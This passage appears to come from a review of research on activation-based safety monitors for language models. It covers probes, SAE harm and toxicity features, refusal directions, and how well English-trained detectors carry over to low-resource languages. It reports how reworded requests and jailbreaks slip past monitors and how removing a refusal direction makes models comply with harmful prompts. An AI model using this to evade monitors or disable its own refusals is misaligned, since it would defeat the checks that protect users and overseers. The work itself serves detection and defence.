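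The last column uses unrounded probe scores. Most of the probes' lead on harmful requests disappears when they are compared with the best single judge. The baseline takes the highest of three judges' scores, so one poor judge can spoil the ranking. For example, it combines scores from ShieldGemma, which has an AUROC of 0.965, with scores from Qwen3Guard, which has an AUROC of 0.685.

The probes looked far better against a list of 16 refusal patterns, which they beat by an average of 0.39 across the instruction-tuned models. But the list did worse than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.49. In a further check, the researchers accidentally reversed a large judge's scores, which gave the probe for Qwen3-8B a lead of 0.818. Correcting the error reduced the lead to 0.030.

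The differences of +0.018 and −0.010 are too small to show whether the probe or the judge is better. Li and colleagues chose both the best judge and the best of three probe designs after seeing the test results, and individual comparisons typically had an uncertainty of about ±0.04. Still, it is fairly impressive that a probe given only the prompt came close to a judge that had access to the response.

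### Probes trained on responses

The older probes had learned to recognise harmful requests or refusals. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues trained new probes to predict from the activation at the last prompt token whether the response would be unsafe. They labelled a response unsafe if at least three of four judges rated it unsafe. They removed the question numbers that had revealed some labels, and tested each probe only on requests absent from its training data.

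The domestic violence request that scored 0.998 for harm and 0.069 for an unsafe response comes from this experiment. Both probes used activations from the same layer, but one was trained on request labels and the other on response labels.

| Model | Unsafe responses out of 1,000 | AUROC, all requests (95% interval) | AUROC, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 (0.967–0.995) | 0.973 |
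| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 (0.807–0.947) | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 (0.859–0.932) | 0.810 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 (0.904–0.966) | 0.898 |

The last column matters most, because a probe can seem to predict behaviour when it only recognises harmful requests. Suppose all 49 of Llama's unsafe responses followed the 500 harmful requests. A probe that ranked every harmful request above every harmless one, but ordered the harmful ones at random, would have an AUROC of (500 + 0.5 × 451) / 951 = 0.76. Among harmful requests alone, it would score 0.5. The new probe scores 0.973 on that subset, so it can distinguish harmful requests that Llama will answer unsafely from those it will handle safely.

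Llama scored clearly higher on the subset than the other models. The result also depends on how the model receives the prompt. When Llama continued plain text without its chat template, the AUROC was 0.808, although its responses also differed. Other language models produced all the labels, so errors they share could affect every figure.

### Matching the model's own false alarms

A model's refusals already act as a rough detector of harmful requests, because refusing a harmful request is a correct detection and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. Mishra and colleagues asked whether activation monitors detect harmful requests better than refusals do. They used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests in altered wording. The harmful ones included misspellings, persuasive arguments and jailbreaks, while the harmless ones included jailbreak-style prompts and ordinary instructions with alarming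 words.

A typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts (about 24) and 32% of the harmful ones (about 550). To match this false-alarm rate, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it also flagged 24 harmless prompts, then counted the harmful ones it caught. Otherwise, a monitor could appear better simply by flagging more prompts.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|
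| The model's own refusals | 32 |
| Latent Guard, instruction token | 23 |
| Linear probe, instruction token | 32 |
| Small neural probe, instruction token | 36 |
| Word-count classifier | 24 |
| Small neural classifier on sentence embeddings | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40 |
| Latent Guard, template token | 44 |

These figures are medians over the 15 models. The word-count classifier, the embedding classifier and the two probes were each trained on 2,000 examples per class. An embedding is a vector that a separate model computes to summarise a text's meaning. The best instruction-token probe did about as well as a similar classifier on embeddings, so there is little sign that the monitored model's activations contained extra information about harm.

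Mishra and colleagues also repeated the test with thresholds set on ordinary harmless prompts. Among the harmful prompts that models had answered, the linear probe then flagged 72% of the persuasive ones and 79% of the jailbreaks, much as Zhao and colleagues had found. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless prompts with altered wording. Latent Guard's good result on persuasive requests may therefore partly reflect a tendency to flag unusual prompts.

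### What the template token adds

Latent Guard did better than refusal when it read the template token, but it may have been reading the refusal decision itself. If a model refuses a share r of harmful prompts, the monitor's gain at the matched threshold is

gain = (1 − r) × share of answered prompts flagged − r × share of refused prompts missed

With the median figures, the gain is 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06, or about 10 percentage points. The median gain across individual models was 7.4 points. All of the improvement comes from prompts that count as answered. But the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, and an audit found that only 13 of 135 harmful prompts counted as answered had received harmful help. Most of the other replies were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in different words. Some of the gain therefore reflects refusals that the phrase search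 missed.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether a monitor's scores follow its own model's decisions. For models A and B, they took only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_A be the AUROC of A's monitor for predicting A's refusals on those prompts, and π_B the same for B. Their statistic is

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

The models made opposite decisions, so if the monitors respond only to the request and give identical scores, a π_A of 0.7 means a π_B of 0.3, and Π is 0. Latent Guard had a Π of 0.05 at the instruction token and 0.42 at the template token. The model's own probability of starting with a refusal had a Π of 0.49.

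Across 38 combinations of method, position and training set, every monitor that clearly beat refusal had a Π of at least 0.25. Training the linear probe at the template token on more harm-labelled examples made it worse. With 100 examples per class, it caught 8 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer. Its Π also fell, which fits the idea that its advantage came from reading the decision.

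The overall result hides differences between kinds of prompt. Models refused only 4.7% of harmful requests with persuasive framing, and most activation monitors caught more of them. Probes with enough training also far outperformed refusal when the threshold was set using only alarming but harmless prompts. But at that threshold, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, and models refused 4% of them. The matched threshold is based on only about 24 harmless prompts per model, so a few unusual ones could shift it.

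### Weighing the two studies

The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Li and colleagues predicted unsafe responses to new requests that resembled the training data, while Mishra and colleagues looked for harmful intent in unfamiliar wording. The probes that predicted responses read the last prompt token, where Mishra and colleagues found the model's decision. Reading that token helps predict the response, but it can't be used to check the decision independently.

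Predicting unsafe behaviour requires information about harm as well as refusal, because a model that answers a harmless question is not misbehaving. If new wording makes the model mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, both signals could fail at once. Li and colleagues did not test their new response probes on such rewordings. The probes' high AUROC on familiar prompts is weak evidence that they would still work, since nearly all of Mishra and colleagues' detectors were close to perfect before the wording changed.

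Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this kind of rewording directly. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent, and sampled eight replies to each from Gemma-4-31B. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. A linear probe on the model's activations, set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, gave these results:

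| Wording | Requests answered | Refused requests caught (%) | Answered requests caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 | 67 | 21 |
| Direct | 71 | 84 | 35 |
| Blunt | 12 | 95 | 58 |

The probe mostly caught requests that the model would have refused anyway. Requests were usually still harmful when worded more softly. The model answered 344 requests only in a softer wording, and for 297 of these, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

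The harmfulness reading at the instruction token also fell as the wording softened, so Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave the harm signal intact does not extend to every way of disguising a request. Training a text classifier on all three wordings and matched harmless requests raised its detection of answered requests from 24% to 89%. Better training data may also help a probe, though it is unclear whether it would improve as much.

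### Reading earlier or later tokens

A probe at the last prompt token has a further weakness, since a long jailbreak may bury the request in the middle. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained such probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then placed harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. Doda also tested a sequence model, which looks at how activations change over the user's text. All figures are percentages flagged, and the harmless prompts are from XSTest:

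| Model | Plain harmful, last token | Jailbreaks, last token | Harmless, last token | Jailbreaks, sequence model | Harmless, sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 98.1 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 15.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |

In the missed jailbreaks where Doda could locate the original request, the probe always fired on that request. But it also fired somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt, which weakens this evidence. Classifying prompts by its highest score over all tokens would therefore catch every jailbreak but also flag every harmless prompt.

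The sequence model first compresses each token's activation to 64 numbers. It then uses two hidden Markov models, which describe sequences as moves between a few unobserved states. One learns from harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. For a prompt z with T tokens, the score is

s(z) = [log p_harmful(z) − log p_harmless(z)] / T

A positive score means the harmful model fits the sequence better. Dividing by T keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. The results look excellent, but the test included no harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the sequence model may partly be detecting the templates. Doda presents the model as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor.

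A detector can also read activations from the answer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that harm can become detectable in the generated tokens even when a reading at the prompt missed it. The first few tokens may add little, however. In Li and colleagues' earlier experiments, reading the first generated token or the average of the first eight changed the best AUROC for behaviour by between −0.003 and +0.009 in the three models with repeated runs. Rozenfeld and colleagues instead run GAVEL's detector on every generated token, so it can detect harm that appears late in an answer.

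### Choosing a target

An operator who wants to block harmful requests or find people who repeatedly make them should use a request detector. A high harm score is useful even when the model refuses, because the request still counts as an attempt. The operator should set the detector's threshold using harmless prompts with unusual or alarming wording.

A response probe at the last prompt token is better for forecasting behaviour. A developer could use it to choose which prompts to test fully by generating answers and having a judge assess them, or to estimate how a new model version will behave. The probe would need new training labels if the model's refusal behaviour changed. To guard against jailbreaks, it should be combined with a check that depends less on the model's decision to comply or refuse, such as a separate text classifier.

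A monitor meant to stop harmful output should read the generated tokens. It can then catch an answer that starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later, although some harmful text may already have reached the user by then.

Reading harmfulness and refusal separately can also help diagnose a model's mistakes. High harmfulness with low refusal suggests that the model may comply, a pattern that Aziz and colleagues associate with low-resource languages. The reverse suggests needless refusal. Li and colleagues tried subtracting the refusal probability from the harm probability, so a request with a harm probability of 0.9 gets 0.7 if its refusal probability is 0.2, and 0 if its refusal probability is also 0.9. In the attack test, before any attack took place, this difference had an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.70, so an operator who needs a forecast should probably train on labelled responses instead.

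## How far languages share harm features

A detector built from English text is more likely to work in Hindi or Arabic if the model uses the same features for harm across languages.

### Shared grammar and separate languages

Grammar is a good place to look for shared features, because linguists have labelled concepts such as "plural" and "past tense" consistently in many languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used such labels for 23 languages. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, a model built for those 23 languages. For each concept in each language, they trained a linear probe on middle-layer activations and estimated which 32 SAE features influenced it most. The overlap between languages reached 50% for some concepts. One feature was among the most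 influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

Languages shared features to about the same extent in both models, so a model apparently doesn't need balanced training data to develop shared features. The probes depended on these features. Switching off every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the probes' average score for Llama to 61%, which is close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

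Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares some features across languages. When researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness activated each time. The proportion of features it shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model.

Models also have features for particular languages. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that switching off the two features most specific to a language disturbed the model's predictions far more for text in that language than in others.

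In Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, Farseen Shaikh and two teammates counted the shared and language-specific features in Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters that supports more than 70 languages. They trained an SAE on layer 28 of 36 and ran about 1,000 sentences through the model, each in 61 languages. Of the SAE's 16,384 features, about 76% fired broadly across languages and scripts, 6% fired mainly in one script and 1.4% fired mainly in one language. The rest fitted none of these groups.

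The count of language-specific features is unreliable. An average Irish token activated about 645 features, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati, so a simple count assigned 80% of all language-specific features to Irish. After the team corrected for this, Irish still had 93 of the 226 language-specific features. The 76% may also be too high, because the SAE used about 140 features per token instead of the 64 it was trained with, and some weak features fire almost everywhere.

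The measured overlap between languages also depends on the SAE's training text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares SAEs trained on English Wikipedia with otherwise identical ones trained on several languages. The multilingual SAEs captured more of the structure that languages share. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found that the five main languages in their SAEs' training data had fewer language-specific features than the other languages. Low overlap between two languages can therefore come from the SAE as well as from the model.

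### Toxicity features in 13 languages

The Qwen team looked for shared toxicity features in 13 languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Tatar, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Amharic. They ranked features as elsewhere in *Qwen-Scope*, by how much more often each fires on toxic than on clean text. This gave each language its own top ten at every layer. They then compared the lists by Jaccard overlap:

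J(A, B) = features in both lists / features in at least one list

If two lists of ten features share five, they contain 15 different features in total, so J = 5/15 = 0.33. If they share one, J = 1/19 = 0.05. Even that would be well above chance, because two random lists of ten from the roughly 65,000 features for Qwen3-8B would almost never overlap.

The overlap was highest between related languages, especially European ones, and much lower between distant languages. In both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, it peaked in the middle layers. This fits a common account of multilingual models, in which the early layers process particular words and the last layers prepare words in the output language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and similarly found that the models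 used very similar features across languages but decoded them in language-specific ways.

Jaccard overlap can understate sharing, because a feature that ranks tenth in one language and eleventh in another doesn't count as shared. The Qwen team therefore also tested the English features directly on the other languages. They worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Qwen3-8B gave better and more consistent results than the smaller model.

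The features seem to respond to more than spelling, since the result for Russian is good even though Russian and English use different alphabets. The weak result for Chinese, a high-resource language, suggests that a shortage of training text isn't the only problem.

These scores overstate how well the detector would work in practice, for the same two reasons as in the English test. Half of the texts were toxic, so a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.67. The scores also come from the best layer for each language, which an operator could find only with labelled texts in that language. An operator who has such texts can also use them to choose new features. When the Qwen team did this, combining the best feature from each of several layers helped most in the harder languages.

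### Harm features in eight languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied features that predict whether a model will give a harmful answer. They translated 7,745 English questions about risky uses of technology into German, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Vietnamese and Indonesian. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT answered the questions, and three other models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The votes agreed with human labels about 94% of the time.

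For each layer and language, Upadhyaya and Sikdar then used mutual information to choose three types of features, five of each. *Harm features* are stronger before harmful answers, and *harmless features* are stronger before safe answers and refusals. *Language-identity features* are stronger for prompts in one language than in the others.

They compared these sets by Jaccard overlap and by decoder cosine similarity. The second measure uses w, a feature's direction in the SAE's decoder. For each feature in set A, one finds the most similar direction in set B, and then averages the results:

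DecCos(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ_a max_b cos(w_a, w_b)

Suppose sets A and B have two features each. The first feature in A has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the two features in B, and the second has 0.2 and 0.3. The decoder cosine is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, but the Jaccard overlap is zero because no feature is in both sets. The difference matters because an SAE can represent nearly the same thing with two different features.

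In the early layers, no features predicted harmful answers well, and languages shared almost none of their top features. Sharing rose sharply in the middle layers. In Llama and Gemma it peaked there, but the features that best predicted harmful or safe answers were mostly in the last third of the model. Transferring a detector or an intervention between languages may therefore require choosing between layers where languages share more features and layers where features predict better.

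Qwen2.5 was an exception, with the most sharing in the last third of its layers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the middle-layer peak that the Qwen team found in Qwen3. The studies used different models, and the Qwen team counted features that fired anywhere in a toxic text, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar read only the last token before the model's answer.

Decoder cosine adds little to Jaccard overlap in the comparisons between languages. For harm features in the late layers of Qwen, Arabic and Russian had a Jaccard overlap of 0.515, which corresponds to about 3.4 identical features out of five. Identical features have a cosine similarity of 1, so these alone would give a decoder cosine of about 3.4/5 = 0.68, close to the reported 0.684. Arabic and Russian therefore share most of these features, and the remaining ones have little in common.

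### Why English stands apart

English had the least in common with the other languages in all three models. These are decoder cosines for the late layers:

| Model | Highest for any pair with English | Example of a high pair without English (harm features) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Qwen | 0.25 | 0.68 (Arabic–Russian) |
| Gemma | 0.10 | 0.48 (Indonesian–Vietnamese) |

At one late layer in Llama, the harm features for English and Hindi had a decoder cosine of 0.021, about what random directions would give. This casts some doubt on the many methods that transfer safety training or detectors from English to other languages.

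English may be less isolated inside the models than it appears. The questions were written in English and machine-translated into the other seven languages, and the translations may resemble each other in ways that the originals don't. The SAEs for Llama and Qwen were also trained largely on the Pile, a mostly English collection of text, so they may have divided harm into many narrow features for English but only a few broad ones for the other languages. Repeating the comparison with SAEs trained on balanced multilingual text would help settle this.

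In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified neurons involved in refusal in each language and examined those that other languages shared with English. The shared neurons made up less than 0.3% of all neurons, but disabling them noticeably weakened refusal in the other languages, while disabling random neurons had little effect. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports a similar result for shared pathways. Both results are compatible with a low average overlap, since a few shared components can have a large effect. Both studies looked only for components shared with English, so they can't show whether other languages share more with each other than with English.

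### When removing harm changes the language

A harm feature's direction can overlap with the direction for a language. Suppose the direction for "Hindi" is (0, 1) and the harm feature's direction is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. When the feature fires at strength 5, it adds (4, 3) to the activation. Switching it off removes the harm signal, but it also removes 3 units of "Hindi", and the model may start writing in another language. Switching off a harm feature with the direction (1, 0) would avoid this problem because that direction has no "Hindi" component.

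Upadhyaya and Sikdar call this overlap safety–language entanglement and measure it by the decoder cosine between harm features and language-identity features. In the late layers it averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but was much lower in Gemma. The highest value was 0.57, for Hindi in Qwen. The Jaccard overlap there was only 0.09, so counting identical features would have missed the similarity.

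To see whether entanglement has consequences, they switched off the five harm features for Hindi at one late or middle-to-late layer in each model, during the first 100 tokens of the answer:

| Model | Entanglement at that layer | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) | Highly fluent answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.518 | 27.2 | 8.2 | 76.1 |
| Qwen | 0.541 | 50.9 | 19.6 | 79.3 |
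| Gemma | 0.041 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 95.4 |

After the change, Llama and Qwen wrote much less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma kept to Hindi. Gemma was also far more fluent than the other two, and Qwen, despite its higher entanglement, was slightly more fluent than Llama. Some of the fall in harmful answers may not reflect safer behaviour, because the researchers told the judges to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe.

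Another experiment replaced the harm features for Vietnamese with those for Chinese and switched off the harmless features for Vietnamese. The share of lines in Vietnamese barely changed in Llama, where the two languages' features had a decoder cosine of 0.03. It fell by 5 percentage points in Gemma (decoder cosine 0.22) and by 61 points in Qwen (0.81).

The most convincing test repeated this experiment in Qwen with different features, chosen to be nearly perpendicular to the language-identity features. The rate at which the model wrote in Vietnamese then changed by only about 1 percentage point. The layer and languages were the same, so differences between models can't explain the result. But harmful answers fell only from 19.6% to 17.2%, whereas the original features had reduced them to 15.6%.

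Entanglement is a rough guide more than an exact one. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar tried Llama's harm features on a second dataset, harmful answers fell by about 7 percentage points in each of four languages, with these side effects:

| Language | Entanglement | Change in output language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.182 | 0.039 |
| Arabic | 0.325 | 0.105 |
| Chinese | 0.414 | 0.225 |
| Vietnamese | 0.470 | 0.195 |

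Vietnamese was more entangled than Chinese but changed less. Developers can calculate entanglement before they try an intervention, so they can use it to compare possible features. They still need labelled answers to choose those features in the first place.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar read the activations at the last token before the answer, which may explain part of the entanglement. Activations there have to carry information about the answer's first word, particularly in the late layers. If a refusal in Hindi begins with a Hindi apology, a feature that predicts refusal could also represent that word. Reading activations at tokens within the user's question might give less entangled features, but they didn't test this.

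Entanglement between harm and language directions could affect a monitor's scores, even if the monitor leaves the model unchanged and so can't disturb its output language. If a harm direction overlaps with the direction for Hindi, harmless Hindi text may score higher than harmless English text and cause false alarms.

### Refusal directions in 14 languages

Refusal seems to transfer between languages more easily than individual harm features do. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. They computed a refusal direction from prompts in one language and tested whether changing activations along it affected refusal in the others.

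Without intervention, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance in every language that the model had handled safely. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai had nearly the same effect, with compliance close to or above 90% in most cases. Adding a refusal direction reduced compliance. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the English direction cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

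The refusal directions for different languages were also nearly parallel. This is compatible with Upadhyaya and Sikdar's finding that English is isolated, because languages could share a broad direction and still have different top features. A refusal direction summarises every difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared only the five features that best predicted whether the model's answer would be harmful.

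If the direction is the same everywhere, it is less obvious why models refuse less in some languages. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together outside English, which makes the refusal signal weaker. They measured this with the silhouette score. For one prompt, let a be its average distance from prompts in its own group and b its average distance from the other group:

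s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a prompt's average distance is 2 from its own group and 4 from the other group, its score is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. A score near 0 means the groups overlap. In Llama, the average score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba.

These scores only partly support the explanation. Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, yet Llama complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. The scores were also measured where refusal is strongest, so weak separation there doesn't mean the model failed to recognise harm. Aziz and colleagues found that a harmfulness direction computed from high-resource languages could identify harmful requests in lower-resource languages even when models rarely refused them.

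### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Refusal directions worked least well in Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

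These high starting rates make raw results misleading. Compliance in Tajik could rise by only 8 percentage points, however strongly a direction affected refusal. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the change in compliance by the largest increase possible:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

For example, removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.977, so Δ = 0.098/0.121 = 0.81. A value of 1 means that the model stopped refusing altogether, and a negative value means that it refused more. Ivanova's compliance rates give these values:

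| Language of the direction | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction had a large effect in all four languages. The Belarusian direction worked well in English and Belarusian but less well in the other two. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and that directions from languages with very little refusal don't reliably affect refusal in any language.

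That conclusion fits Bashkir better than Tajik. The Tajik direction had an effect of 0.63 in Belarusian, larger than the Belarusian direction's effect in Tajik. The effects measured in Bashkir and Tajik are also uncertain, because the model originally refused so few prompts in those languages. For the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, the margin of error includes zero.

A direction from Bashkir or Tajik may be weak because the procedure is meant to use only harmful prompts that the model tends to refuse, and these are rare in both languages. The model can still refuse in Bashkir and Tajik when given a stronger signal. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The drop in Belarusian was much smaller in percentage points, from 24% to 1%.

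"Compliance" here means only that the model didn't refuse. In Belarusian, the model complied with 24% of harmful prompts, but the attack success rate was 16%. The gap could be wider in Bashkir and Tajik if the model often writes nonsense in those languages.

In Ivanova's results, ranking the languages by the distance between harmful and harmless prompts matched their ranking by refusal more closely than in Wang and colleagues' results. The silhouette score was 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. The Bashkir and English refusal directions were almost perpendicular at the layer used for the main comparison, but more similar at later layers, so some of the apparent lack of transfer may come from testing a single layer. The results also rest on one model and on machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which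 helps least with Bashkir. Some of the Bashkir prompts may therefore be less clearly harmful than the English originals.

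## English-trained detectors in other languages

Features shared across languages may allow a detector trained on English texts to work in Spanish or Swahili. An operator needs to know how much harm the detector catches in those languages and how many harmless messages it flags.

### Good results in high-resource languages

All of GAVEL's excitation texts are in English. Rozenfeld and colleagues picked four of their nine misuses at random and tested the detector for Mistral-7B on Spanish and Mandarin conversations. The table shows the percentage of misuse conversations it caught, with the false positive rate in brackets:

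| Misuse | English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 100 (0) | 95 (0) | 94 (0) |
| Phishing | 95 (0) | 95 (2) | 86 (1) |
| Reinforcing delusions | 90 (1) | 95 (0) | 90 (1) |
| Tax authority scam | 86 (0) | 97 (0) | 98 (0) |

On average, the detector caught 93% of misuse in English, 96% in Spanish and 92% in Mandarin. Although it was trained on English, it found tax scams more easily in the other two languages, perhaps because translation made the threats blunter. But its English result for tax scams varied between 86% and 94% in different parts of the paper, so gaps of this size may have little to do with language. The figures rule out a large drop in detection outside English, but they are too unstable for finer comparisons.

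The main text does not explain how the researchers produced the Spanish and Mandarin conversations. If a model translated them from the English ones, they repeat the way GPT-4.1 portrays scams. Rozenfeld and colleagues conclude that writing the datasets in one popular language is enough, but this goes beyond their evidence because Spanish and Mandarin are both high-resource languages.

Gallifant and colleagues found a larger loss for toxicity. They trained classifiers on SAE features from two 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, using texts in one language, and tested them on the others. English-trained classifiers had F1 scores 15–20% lower in Spanish, Russian and German than classifiers trained in those languages. Transfer from German to Chinese was especially poor. (The paper's description of the dataset lists French where its charts show German.)

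The gap stayed about the same whether the researchers used a small part of the training data or all of it, so more English examples would probably not close it. Translating the texts into English before classifying them did not help either. Using only the 10 to 50 features that differed most between toxic and clean texts gave a lower best score than using all features, but a higher average across language pairs. Some of the other features may correlate with toxicity only in the training language.

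Toxicity detection may transfer less well than detection of the misuses in GAVEL, because insults differ more between languages than requests for bank details do. Gallifant and colleagues left low-resource languages for future work.

### Falling refusal, readable harm

Aziz and colleagues did include low-resource languages. They gave three models the same harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages and measured the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused:

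| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. Refusals were identified by a language model, which labelled 146 of 600 replies as refusals in a check where human annotators labelled 127, so the true refusal rates in these languages may be slightly lower.

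A model may answer a harmful request in Khmer because its activations carry no signal that the request is harmful, or because the signal is present but doesn't lead to refusal. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from ten pooled high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other 13. Harmful requests usually scored higher than harmless ones, with AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including some where the model rarely refused. The researchers conclude that the harm signal is often present but doesn't lead to refusal.

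They also found that harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores than those in high-resource languages. A detector can then rank requests correctly and still miss them. The invented English scores below come from the two-dimensional example used earlier, with its threshold of 3.9. Languages A and B are also invented:

| Language | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | AUROC | Harmful texts caught at 3.9 |
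|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.6, 6.6, 7.0 | 0.8, 1.2, 2.2 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Language A | 2.9, 3.5, 3.8 | 0.1, 0.6, 1.4 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 |
| Language B | 1.0, 2.4, 3.1 | 0.9, 1.8, 2.6 | 0.67 | 0 of 3 |

In language A, all three harmful texts score above every harmless one, but the English threshold catches none of them. An operator could fix this by recalibrating with one harmful text that scores 3.5 and one harmless text that scores 0.6. A threshold halfway between them, at 2.05, would catch all three harmful texts without a false alarm.

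Recalibration can't do the same for language B, where the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap. A threshold of 2.1 catches two of the three harmful texts and flags one of the three harmless ones, and no other threshold is clearly better.

### Recalibrating with a few examples

Aziz and colleagues took equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in the target language, chose the threshold with the highest F1 on them, and tested it on other requests. One or two examples of each kind often improved the results, especially for Qwen and Llama, whose original thresholds fitted poorly. Computing a new direction from the same examples usually worked less well, which makes sense because a direction has thousands of entries rather than the single number in a threshold.

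They also built a slightly richer classifier. It reduces each activation to ten numbers, which together keep everything that the directions for the ten high-resource languages measure, and applies logistic regression to them. To see whether this classifier was useful, they let it control an intervention. When it judged a request harmful, the system added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations, and otherwise it removed that direction. The next table shows the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over six low-resource languages:

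| Model | No intervention | No target-language examples | 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Without target-language examples, the system improved two models and made Llama worse. Nothing in the high-resource data would have warned an operator of this.

With the examples, the classifier recognised 85% of harmful requests for Qwen, 91% for Gemma and 68% for Llama. In Amharic, it recognised 84% for Qwen, although the unmodified model had refused only 4%. The model still answered many of these requests after the system had added the direction, so low scores are not the only reason it fails to refuse. This problem doesn't affect a monitor that only raises an alarm.

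Examples from one low-resource language sometimes helped detection in another. For Gemma, the average F1 was 0.91 whether the examples came from the language tested or from a different one. For Llama, it was 0.80 with examples from the same language and 0.63 with examples from another. Neither script nor language family explained which language pairs worked.

Google Translate produced most of the non-English requests, so Aziz and colleagues also used two sets of harmful prompts that native speakers had translated, written or edited. One set covers risks specific to Indonesia, such as regional separatism, in five language varieties. The best classifiers had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for Qwen, 0.90 for Gemma and 0.71 for Llama on this set. They did worst on prompts about leaks of private information, misleading claims and excessive reliance on chatbots, probably because these prompts contain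 fewer openly alarming words.

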